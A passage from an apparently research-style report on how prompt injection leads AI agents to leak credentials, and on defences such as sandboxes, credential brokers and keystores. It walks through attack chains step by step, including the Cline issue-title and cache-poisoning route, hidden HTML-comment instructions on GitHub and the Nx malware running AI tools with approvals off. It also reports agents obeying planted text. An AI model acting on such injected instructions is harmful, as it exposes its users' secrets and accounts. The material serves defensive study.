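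Newer models might resist prompt injection so well that it no longer matters whether they can read a key, and there is evidence of progress. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests from 2024, and the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Anthropic reported that roughly 0.1% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on another benchmark. The user-wording study found large differences between products, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

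But the two models that did well on AgentDojo did badly on newer attacks. In OpenClaw, Li and colleagues' attacks planted lasting instructions in 64.7% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gap comes from the different software and from selecting attacks that had already worked. Even so, a model's score on a well-known set of attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar ones. The SSH study also supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 2.2% to 97.8% when only the text's location changed.

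Newer models aren't always more resistant. In the sign-in tests, GPT-5.6-luna leaked slightly more often than the older GPT-5-mini (49.9% versus 45.8%). In the poisoned projects, attacks succeeded more often against Codex than against any other agent tested, whether it ran GPT-5.4 or the newer GPT-5.5.

Changes outside the model sometimes had larger effects. With GPT-5.4 in both cases, attacks that tried to plant lasting instructions succeeded 64.7% of the time in OpenClaw and 9.3% of the time in SeClaw, a similar agent designed for security. However, SeClaw completed only 39.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 76% for OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues compared defences on AgentDojo using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases without a defence, 18.8% when the software marked outside text as data, and 0.4% with a filter on the agent's tools.

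If a better model cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 1%, it still prevents most of the attacks that would have worked, and a company can often switch models in a day. This may be enough protection for a low-value API key that its owner can cancel in minutes, but it is not enough for a certificate authority's key, because the attacker can keep trying.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

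At Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 independent attempts for about a 63% chance of at least one success. At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts would give the same chance (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

| Independent attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

To keep the total risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the success rate of each attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

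Real attempts are not independent, because they share a model, a machine and an attacker. Suppose the 1% average arises because one agent in every 100 always leaks its key and the other 99 never do. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent then has only a 1% chance of getting its key. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen agents has about a 63% chance of getting at least one key. The formula is therefore a better guide to the risk across many companies than to the risk for any one of them.

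The Claude Code experiment shows a milder version of this. Leaving out the trivial goal of repeating a phrase, the researchers tried 39 starting texts on each of the other eight goals, revising each text up to ten times. Of the 312 combinations, 13 succeeded, about 4%. If each combination had had the same independent chance of success, all 39 texts would have been expected to fail for one or two of the eight goals (about 19%), but they failed for four. Some goals were harder than others, and more attempts of the same kind might never have achieved the harder ones.

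Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. In the same experiment, a single disguised text with no revisions achieved one of the nine goals, while the full method achieved five. The system also reused texts that had worked, so one success made the next more likely.

Small experiments can't show that an attack's success rate is low enough to ignore. If an attack fails in all 15 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. The 720 failed attempts on Claude Code that Willison reported are much stronger evidence, but the true rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. Even then, the result would cover only the attacks tested, not new ones such as Rehberger's.

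## Field data on stored credentials and real attacks

The experiments used fake secrets on test machines. In real use, the danger also depends on where people leave credentials and how often attackers try to steal them.

### Credentials in agent skills

A skill is a downloadable package that teaches an agent a task. It contains written instructions, which the agent's software adds to the model's context, and usually scripts for the agent to run. The scripts often run directly on the user's machine under the user's account, so they can read whatever the agent's other tools can read.

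Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied SkillsMP, a public marketplace that had listed 170,226 skills by 12 February 2026. They took a random sample of 17,022, or one in ten, and narrowed it in four steps:

1. A keyword search looked for signs of credentials, such as the standard first line of a private key file. It found none in 8,343 skills, which the researchers set aside.
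2. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, looked for code that sends, prints or saves a credential. A similar check covered the written instructions. This left 3,156 skills.
3. In the dynamic tests, the researchers ran each of these skills with Claude Code in its own container, with made-up credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Each skill did its normal task three times, then three more times with a crude prompt injection in the content it read. The researchers monitored network traffic, files and printed output, and 1,427 skills showed signs of a leak.
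4. Three of the researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose. They judged 907 skills harmless because, for example, a skill has to send an API key to the service it uses.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate security issues. The researchers attributed the issues in 437 of these skills to carelessness and those in the other 83 to malice.

The sample is large enough that the share for the whole marketplace is probably between 2.8% and 3.3%, or roughly 5,200 skills. Missed leaks are a bigger concern than sampling error, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and followed a credential only within a single function. The figure also counts all skills equally, regardless of how many people installed them, so it doesn't show how many users are exposed.

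#### Debug output

The careless skills had 1,371 issues, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) involved credentials in printed output or similar messages. Those 1,007 made up 59% of all 1,708 issues.

Most of these leaks start when a programmer adds a line that prints an access token, to check that a login works, and forgets to remove it. If a person runs the program, the token appears only on their own screen, and they already have it. But when an agent runs it, the output goes back to the model as the tool's result, so the token enters the context and an attacker only has to get the model to repeat it. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

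Chen, Zhang and colleagues count a credential as leaked once it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed, but a credential in the agent's context hasn't yet reached a thief. They found that 68 of the 520 skills (13.1%) actively sent credentials to an attacker. Their claim that 89.6% of the affected skills are immediately exploitable is therefore too strong if it means a thief could collect the credentials at once. In most cases the thief would still need a way to get the credential out of the agent.

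The paper also says that these 466 skills, 89.6% of the 520, leaked during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with its test results. In those tests, 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the paper describes them as behaving normally until they encountered hostile text. "Normal execution" may include ordinary tasks in which the skill reads an injection.

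The 237 skills are the most relevant to prompt injection. Together with 91 that leaked consistently in ordinary runs and also under attack, they make up about 10% of the 3,156 skills tested. A skill counted if it leaked in at least one of three attacked runs, even if only to a log or the screen, so 10% is not a rate of successful theft.

#### Private keys among the leaks

The researchers found 249 credentials written directly into the files of 107 skills, where anyone who downloaded a skill could read them. About 83% were API keys, tokens, passwords and OAuth login credentials, so at most about one in six could be private keys.

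While signing code, one skill for packaging Mac software wrote an unencrypted 4096-bit RSA private key to a temporary folder that all accounts share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say any process on the machine could take the key. That depends on the file's permissions, but the agent's own tools could read it regardless.

One of the malicious skills was presented as a system administration tool but sent the user's SSH private key to an attacker. It was named badguy1, which suggests a test more than a serious attempt at deception. The researchers don't report a victim. This kind of skill steals the key with its own code, so the attacker only needs the model to run the script.

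Commit messages for 72% of the skills with built-in credentials mentioned AI coding tools. The researchers suggest that such tools spread insecure habits, but they give no comparable figure for the other skills. If developers wrote 72% of all skills with AI help, the finding would not link the tools to insecure habits.

Developers fixed 91.6% of the built-in credentials after the researchers reported them, but more than 50 forks still contained credentials that the original projects had deleted. An owner who finds a key in a public project has to revoke it, because deleting it leaves the copies in forks usable.

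### An audit of nine working agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents in use at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. An audit on 11 March 2026 found serious problems on three of the machines.

| Machine | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials in the shell's settings file, and a configuration file of credentials that every account could read |
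| Boromir | Another configuration file that every account could read, and a .env file containing tokens |
| Gandalf | An Amazon cloud key in the shell's settings file, and several .env files |

Credentials stored in .bashrc, the shell's settings file, become environment variables whenever someone opens a new terminal session. If Galadriel's agent started from such a session, an injected instruction to print its environment variables would have revealed all 12 credentials at once.

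The company fixed the four most serious findings the same day. It removed the credentials from the settings files and made the configuration files readable only by their owner. The permission change keeps out other accounts but not the agent, whose own account has to read the file. The company also saved backups of the old settings files, but Maiti doesn't say where, or whether the company replaced the credentials. If a backup is on the same machine, the agent could still get the old credentials from it. The .env files remained unresolved.

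The company had introduced a more secure standard setup in February and another two days before the audit. The result suggests that credentials accumulate in convenient places even when an operator pays attention to security, though nine machines at one company are too few to establish how common this is. Maiti runs a security firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

The named credentials were API keys and access tokens. But the company also uses private keys, since Maiti's list of credentials to move into a credential broker includes Google service-account keys.

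The auditor was an AI agent with SSH access to all nine machines. SSH logins for software normally use a private key, so the auditor probably had the most valuable key in the fleet. It read files on machines where other agents handled outside content. Maiti acknowledges that anyone who compromised it would gain access to every machine. The company limited the auditor's permissions and kept logs that the auditor couldn't alter. The logs would help investigators after a theft but wouldn't prevent the auditor from disclosing a key it could read.

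### Hidden instructions on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware studied what real attackers try. They searched GitHub for instructions that agents can read but people normally can't see. Their data included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, roughly 95 million, plus about 48 million older items and comments from GH Archive, an independent record of public GitHub activity.

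They looked for HTML comments, notes that GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but keeps in the underlying text. Guan also used HTML comments in his attack on Copilot. Two language models then sorted the results, and people checked what remained.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contains hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model suspects instructions to an AI | 34,448 |
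| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that the text is meant for an AI | 2,281 |
| Attack on someone else's agent | 43 |

The human review was essential because the stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real attacks. The other 11 attacks were among items it had labelled less serious.

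Most of the 2,281 confirmed items were instructions that projects gave their own agents. The 43 attacks amounted to about one in every 3.3 million items collected. Of these, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do something else for the attacker's benefit, and 8 to make it give a false verdict, such as approving a suspicious issue.

The attackers often tailored their attacks to the target project. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular kind of agent that the project used, and nine attacks mentioned tools or output fields that appear only in the project's own setup files. One attack, filed with Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026, was hidden in a plausible report about API keys with special characters. It told the agent to copy its GitHub access token, in encoded form, into a variable with an innocent name. If a later step printed that variable, GitHub's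 filter for secrets in logs wouldn't detect the encoded token.

In most of the attacks on secrets, the attackers asked for environment variables, .env files or GitHub tokens. Nakibly and Babo don't describe any attacks in which they asked specifically for a private key, but an agent that printed its whole environment would also print any private key stored there.

Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers use to confirm that an attack works, and most of the accounts were well established, with a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell what the sender intends.

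On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the targeted projects had itself removed an attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that later searches old issues can still read the instructions.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the 43 attacks could work. They gave each of five models the item's full text and a role suited to the attack, such as sorting new issues. The model could request four mock tools, including one to run shell commands and one to post comments, and the researchers recorded each request without carrying it out. They repeated the test with the hidden text removed and counted an attack as successful only if the model tried to take the action the attack called for when the hidden text was present but not when it was removed.

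| Model | Attacks followed, of 43 | No answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest model, followed 19% of the attacks, including four of the 19 aimed at secrets. In one, it contacted the attacker's server and tried to print some environment variables. In another, it tried to send details of the build server to the attacker. An outsider can see a printed variable only if the output is public, so not all four successes would have been thefts.

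A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, fast model, because it costs less. The most vulnerable model in the test is a small, fast one, so it is the type that strangers can reach most easily.

The four other models did well, but Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for about half of the attacks. It also failed to answer six of the 43 items after the researchers removed the hidden text. Returning no answer protects a credential, but it also leaves the agent's work undone.

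Each model gave only one response to each attack, so an attack that failed once might succeed on another attempt. Even if we treat each model's results as 43 independent trials, zero successful attacks is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 7%. For the 19 attacks on secrets alone, that limit is about 15%. Four of those 19 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-luna, which is consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 46%.

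A single response also covers only an agent's first step. A real agent would receive the result of its command and continue, which gives it more chances to disclose a secret or to detect a problem. The researchers wrote their own instructions for the agents. A real project's software might also block an action the model requested, or provide tools that make the theft easier.

The collection undercounts attacks because it excludes any written in visible text. It would have missed the attack on Cline, which used the title of an issue.

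### The theft of Cline's publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Developers can install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this version was available for about eight hours and contained no other changes. The company found no theft of user data.

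The token was a bearer secret, and its theft is beyond dispute. Whether prompt injection led to the theft takes more work to establish.

In December 2025, Cline set up Claude on a build server to sort new GitHub issues and let it run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into Claude's instructions. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February.

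Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from an issue title to a publishing token, even though the job that ran Claude didn't have one:

1. The title tells Claude to install a helper package before it continues. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code on the build server.
2. The code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older, legitimate files.
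3. The code puts altered files in their place.
4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs in a job that has the publishing tokens.

The attack only requires Claude to install a package that seems relevant to its task, much like the helper program in Willison's hypothetical attack. Claude never sees the tokens and doesn't have to follow an instruction to steal anything. Khan tested the first step, installing the package, on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the instruction every time.

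Michael Bargury searched GH Archive, with the help of an AI tool, for evidence that someone had used the attack. Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", opened an issue in the real project on 28 January. The issue's title contained an injection that closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible on GitHub. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The issue was later deleted, and Bargury recovered it from the archive.

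| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was vulnerable | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's own description | Confirmed |
| Someone tried to inject it | The archived issue of 28 January | Confirmed |
| The agent obeyed | No published log of its actions | Inferred |
| The attacker altered the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job from 31 January to 3 February | Likely |
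| The attacker stole the npm token through the nightly job | Someone used the token on 17 February | Theft confirmed, route inferred |

Cline says only that an attacker "could" have used an issue title this way. Khan calls the sorting agent "the most obvious path" into the build server but says it's unclear whether the attacker took it. Bargury is more confident and dates the compromise to when the issue was opened, but that doesn't prove the attempt succeeded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) also uses the word "reportedly".

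The inference is still strong. The attempt matches a method that had worked in every test on a copy of the project, and signs of the next step appeared three days later. No published evidence points to another route. Prompt injection was therefore probably the way in, and a log of Claude installing the package would confirm this.

Cline replaced its credentials after Khan's article but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the stolen one active. Staff believed the job was done because a management page showed no active tokens. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything, but the stolen token worked for another six days.

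A private signing key supplied to the nightly job would have been just as exposed. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and removed the agents that sorted issues.

### s1ngularity: malware that used AI tools

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular software build tool, on npm. The incident became known as s1ngularity, after the name of the public GitHub repositories where the malware put what it stole. When a developer installed the package, the malware searched the machine for AI command-line tools, including Claude's and Gemini's. If it found one, it started the tool with approval requests turned off and asked it to list files likely to contain credentials or cryptocurrency wallets, including any with a common SSH private key filename.

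The Nx attackers already had code running on the machine, under the developer's account, and used the AI tool as a flexible way to search for files. Their malware gave the tool instructions directly, as a user would, so the attack didn't depend on the tool treating outside content as a command, although news reports often group it with prompt injection. The Cline attacker apparently worked in the opposite order, using text to get code running on a machine.

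Removing the AI tools would not have protected the keys, because the malware could open the same files itself. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages or bug reports would not have helped either.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Attackers are not the only ones who send hidden requests to agents. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions for AI agents in place of normal results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a long error message that told the agent to send back:

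- the computer's login name, the email address used for Git commits and the public internet address
- the names of the agent and its model, which it was to look up in configuration files and environment variables
- the location of the project's code
- a description of its current task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use

The list included no private keys, passwords or tokens. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

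The company confirmed it had sent the messages. It said that frequent requests from the user's agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it wanted the information only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The developer could also trigger the message with a single request if it identified itself as coming from the official tool. Another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour at all. The earlier burst of requests may have somehow marked the developer's account, but that is a guess.

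In this case, the owner of a major cloud service itself sent agents instructions in an error message, over a genuine connection. Agents in Fu and colleagues' experiment were most likely to obey text that arrived as an error message, but the attacker first had to control a service that the agent used. The cloud service's message also directed agents to environment variables and configuration files, where many operators keep keys. An agent that responded by sending a whole configuration file could have disclosed credentials that nobody had asked for.

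### How many private keys have attackers stolen this way?

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a private key through prompt injection. The theft of Cline's npm token is the only confirmed theft of a bearer secret among them that injection probably caused. The malware in the Nx attack may well have taken private keys, but not by injecting text into an agent's task. In the known cases where injected text led agents to disclose private keys, the keys went to researchers.

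Thefts of private keys may be less common partly because build servers, where strangers can most easily reach an agent, hold more tokens than private keys. An attacker who wants to publish malicious software through npm needs a token, so a signing key may not be worth stealing. But this wouldn't make a private key stored in the same place any safer.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Cline learned of its loss because the thief published something everyone could see. Before that, the company had checked every release and found nothing wrong, even though a stranger held a working token. If the thief had copied a signing key and kept it for later, the same check would have found nothing.

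Evidence of an attack can also disappear. Bargury could reconstruct the attack because GH Archive had saved the issue. By August 2026, according to Nakibly and Babo, the archive contained only about 2% of new issues. An attacker who deleted an issue within minutes would now probably leave no public copy. Email attacks on personal agents never appear in such an archive, and a company that finds such an attack has little reason to announce it.

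Suppose only 5% of private key thefts by prompt injection became public and were correctly traced to it. After 58 thefts, there would still be about a 5% chance that none was publicly known to be a prompt injection attack (0.95^58 ≈ 0.05). The true share is unknown, so the number of known cases can't put a useful upper limit on the number of thefts.

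## Tests of keeping the credential outside the agent

If agents leak keys because they can read them, removing that access should stop the theft even when the model still follows the attacker's instructions. Few published tests repeat a successful injection with the credential stored where the agent can't read it, and even fewer use a private key.

### Deny rules and sandboxes

The simplest defence is a deny rule, a setting that stops an agent from reading particular files. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the Codex documentation, suggests exact paths for fixed locations such as the SSH key folder, and patterns for .env files, which can be anywhere in a project. The operating system enforces these rules on the commands Codex runs. If it can't enforce a rule, Codex refuses to run the command.

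Claude Code's sandbox is less strict by default. According to Anthropic, it is off until the user turns it on, and even then commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. It has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name each file and environment variable. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise.

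A sandbox rule that blocks a key file also covers only some of the ways an agent can read it:

| What tries to read the file | Does the sandbox rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| A shell command, or a program it starts | Yes |
| Claude Code's built-in file reader | No, it follows separate permission rules |
| An MCP server on the same machine | No, it runs with the user's full access |
| A command that Claude Code retries outside the sandbox | No, though the user may have to approve the retry |

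Google's Antigravity had the opposite gap, blocking the file reader but not the shell. A University of Vermont guide recommends centrally managed permission rules for files that Claude should never touch, because users can't override them. Even these rules don't control what an MCP server does once it is running. Codex's file rules likewise don't apply to MCP servers, or to actions the user has approved as exceptions.

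Blocking an agent's access to a key can also stop the agent from doing its job. On Linux, Git can use SSH inside Claude Code's sandbox, but it may need to read the key file because the sandbox can block the connection to ssh-agent. If a developer blocks the SSH folder, the agent may no longer be able to push code, and the developer may then unblock the folder.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script prepares the machine, then removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password needed only to download private software, but not for a commit-signing key, which the agent needs at the end of its work. A setup script could also leave a copy of a secret behind, like the standard download step on GitHub's build servers that saved an access token in the project folder.

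The earlier comparison of four personal agents fits the prediction, since only OpenClaw, which had no sandbox, disclosed the secrets. The agents also differed in other ways, so the lack of a sandbox may not be the only reason.

### Credentials that expire

Operators can also make a stolen credential less useful to a thief. Kim and colleagues contrast credentials that last for an agent's whole session with tokens that expire automatically, which leave less time for misuse.

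How much a short-lived token helps depends on how quickly the thief uses it. In the attack on Copilot CLI, the stolen file reached the attacker after 28 seconds. If it had contained a token valid for one hour, the attacker would still have had more than 99% of that hour to use it. The thief who stole Cline's npm token apparently waited about two weeks before using it, so a one-day token would have expired by then. But a thief who knew the token would expire might have acted sooner.

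Expiry also offers little protection if the agent can read a credential that produces new tokens, such as a Google service-account key. An operator would have to keep that key outside the agent and give the agent only the tokens. Even then, an attacker who can steer the agent can steal each new token as it arrives.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that issues each agent a certificate when it starts and deletes that identity when it stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. The platform also runs MCP servers in separate containers and normally gives a secret only to the server that needs it. However, the agent's saved files survive a restart, so any credential saved in them would too. The authors work for the company that makes the platform, and the paper compares its features with those of competitors but does not test it with attacks.

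Limiting what a credential can do is useful for the same reason. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* acknowledges that code written by an agent can read the key that connects the agent's machine to OpenAI. That key can only make that connection, and OpenAI tells customers to keep their more powerful application key off the machine.

### How a brokered request works

A credential broker lets the agent use a credential that it can't read. Docker's product for running coding agents in isolation includes one, which Docker's *Manage credentials* describes. Suppose an agent inside the sandbox wants to post a comment on GitHub:

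1. The agent's tool prepares a request to GitHub with a meaningless placeholder where the access token should be.
2. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox. The broker checks whether the destination belongs to a service for which it has a credential.
3. The broker looks up the real token and writes it into the request in place of the placeholder.
4. The broker sends the request to GitHub and passes the answer back to the agent.

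An injected command that prints the agent's environment would reveal only the placeholder. If the agent sent the placeholder to an attacker's server, the broker would not replace it, because that server isn't an approved destination.

The broker has to read a request before it can change it, but most web traffic is encrypted. Anthropic describes two solutions. The broker can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's machine to trust certificates that the broker issues. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool that has a service outside the sandbox make the authenticated request.

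Replacing a placeholder works for bearer secrets because they travel in the request. A private key isn't sent, so the broker has to produce the signature. Claude Code's sandbox does something similar for Amazon's cloud service, whose customers sign requests with a secret key that they share with Amazon, not with half of a key pair. The agent's command signs the request with a placeholder, then the sandbox's proxy signs it again with the real key. Some requests, such as streaming uploads, fail because the proxy can't recalculate the signature.

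For SSH keys, Docker forwards the developer's ssh-agent connection into the sandbox. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* shows how an AI agent can sign commits this way while the private key stays outside the sandbox.

In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Micah Lee objects that forwarding his usual ssh-agent would give the AI agent access to everything his key can reach. So he runs a second ssh-agent that holds only a key made for AI agents, and he registers that key with GitHub for signing but not for login. An attacker who steered his AI agent could get a malicious commit signed but couldn't use the key to open his other projects. For uploads, the AI agent has a GitHub token that expires and works only on selected projects.

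#### Vaults that release the secret

A vault may protect credentials much less than a broker does, even though both store them centrally. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how an agent can prove its identity to HashiCorp Vault, receive a token and retrieve the secrets it needs. This spares the operator from storing a vault password on the agent's machine. But the agent's process then holds the raw secrets, and OpenAI warns that code an agent writes can read a stored secret placed in its environment.

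Infisical, which makes secrets-management software, says in its documentation that most of its products deliver secrets to software the customer trusts, while its Agent Proxy is for software that should never receive a secret. Agents that read strangers' text are software of the second kind.

### Sixteen probes of a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, on 27 September 2026. Although it is called a vault, the broker adds credentials to requests instead of releasing them. Code running in the agent's sandbox receives only the name of a connector, which is a stored record that pairs a credential with the web address where the broker may use it.

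The researchers ran test code in the sandbox and looked for the credential where an attacker would probably look. They also checked that the connector worked, since a sandbox with no network access would have passed the other tests.

| What the test code tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Read its environment variables | None of the 20 looked like a credential |
| Open 12 common credential files | None existed |
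| Inspect its own request to GitHub | The request contained no credential |
| Contact three sites that repeat back whatever they receive | No credential came back |
| Call OpenAI's API without a connector for it | OpenAI rejected the request for lack of a credential |
| Ask two cloud providers' internal services for credentials | No answer within six seconds |
| Call GitHub's API through the connector | GitHub accepted the request and identified the account |

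The researchers scored 16 probes in seven areas, and all 16 had the expected security outcome. Separately, a connector for economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis failed because the broker put the API key in the request's header instead of the web address, where the service expected it. The mistake leaked nothing, but it shows that a broker has to know how each service accepts credentials.

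These results support the prediction. The test code did what a fully obedient agent might do, and it found no credential. But 16 probes chosen by the product's own makers leave many routes untested. The search covered common token formats and could have missed others. The researchers didn't test redirects from an approved site to another address, or an approved site controlled by an attacker. The tests used only bearer secrets.

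The researchers also didn't run a prompt injection benchmark, which they call the most valuable next step. Its main benefit would be to measure misuse. In their own risk ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, the broker lowers the risk of an agent finding a credential on its machine from 20 to 4, but the risk from indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12.

### CapSeal: a broker that runs SSH commands

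Jin and colleagues published the design of CapSeal in April 2026. To use a credential, an agent first describes the planned action. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that action in that session. Another process that copied the handle couldn't use it. The handle resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, a reference that carries its own limited permission.

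For web requests, a handle can specify the site, the page and the structure of the data the agent may send. The broker also removes any credentials that the site repeats in its response.

CapSeal's broker logs in over SSH and runs the command itself, whereas Docker forwards ssh-agent. In one of the researchers' tests, the handle named one server and one user account, allowed a command with at most three arguments, and limited the output to 2,048 bytes. The broker also checks the server's public key, so an attacker can't redirect the connection to an impostor. However, tools that expect an ordinary SSH connection have to change.

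The paper's abstract mentions only a plan for an evaluation, but the paper reports results. The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems in which the agent held the credential directly. They used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, and apparently ran about 100 trials of each kind, judging by the margins of error.

| Outcome | Agent holds the credential | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| An API key leaked | 100% | 0% |
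| An SSH private key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| The agent used a credential outside its permitted purpose | 0% | 0% |
| A legitimate request succeeded | 100% | 100% |

The API key result is what we would expect if the explanation is right, since the same attempts always succeeded when the agent held the key and never succeeded when the broker held it. We can't tell from the SSH result whether CapSeal protects private keys, because the private key didn't leak from the unprotected systems either. The test of unauthorised use has the same problem. Jin and colleagues don't explain why these attacks failed everywhere.

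CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, so speed is not a reason to avoid a broker.

### What an injected agent can still do

If the invented company moves its service-account key to a broker, the bug report's instruction to print the environment no longer reveals the key. But the attacker can instead ask the agent to delete the company's stored files, and the broker will add the credential to that request if its rules allow deletion.

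*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that an attacker can do harm without stealing a credential. Hossen tested agents that use a web browser in which their user is already signed in. A two-sentence note on a page told the agent to approve an outsider's access to the user's account, or to register a web address for receiving the account's notifications. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs. An outsider who gains access this way no longer needs the agent, just as they wouldn't if they had stolen a key.

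Hossen then made the service itself check each request against details the user had specified in the task before the agent started. The agent still sent the malicious request in all 70 runs, but the service rejected every one, and it accepted the legitimate requests in the control runs. Of the tests in this section, this one shows most clearly that a check outside the model can work even when the model is fooled, although it tested misuse of the credential, not theft. The check only works when the user can say in advance exactly what the agent should approve, so a request to "deal with my notifications" wouldn't be specific enough.

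*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a more general gateway that holds credentials and checks each tool call against rules the agent can't read or change. Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models. The models he fully evaluated refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, including payments, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

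The gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. An operator who installs a broker but leaves the old key file in place has the same problem.

Kodathala also acknowledges that the gateway can't stop an injected action that the user is entitled to take, unless a specific rule forbids it. The gateway doesn't prevent harm from a series of permitted actions either. For example, if an agent is allowed to read customer records and post public comments, an attacker could combine the two to publish the records.

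### The broker's own copy

The credential still exists in software, because the broker needs its raw value to add it to a request or sign with it. Like the certificate program in the invented company, the broker must therefore run under a different account or on a different machine from the agent.

Docker's broker normally keeps credentials in the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without one, it saves them in an ordinary file and warns the user that only file permissions protect them. The file is outside the sandbox, so the agent can't read it, but any other program running as that user can.

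Maiti proposes putting all of an agent's credentials, including its Google service-account keys, in a separate container beside the agent's. An attacker who took over the agent could send requests through the credential container but wouldn't get the keys. Breaking into the credential container would expose every credential in it. Kenney and colleagues illustrate the risk of storing many credentials together with the example of Hugging Face, which in June 2024 reported unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored on its platform and advised them to replace their credentials.

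Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with administrator access to the broker's machine, who could read the keys from its memory. They suggest that future versions could bind the keys to a security chip.

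## Hardware keystores: an experiment on theft and misuse

A hardware keystore can create a private key, store it and sign with it internally, so unlike a credential broker, it doesn't need a copy of the key in ordinary memory. Examples include the TPM (a small security chip in many computers), smart cards, and hardware security modules (HSMs), which are specialised devices for valuable keys.

### How a keystore signs

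Programs usually communicate with these devices through PKCS#11, a standard interface maintained by the standards body OASIS. To get a signature, a program goes through four steps:

1. It opens a session, which is a connection to the device.
2. It logs in, usually with a PIN.
3. It searches for the key and receives a handle, a number that identifies the key in later requests.
4. It sends the handle and the data to sign, and the device returns the signature.

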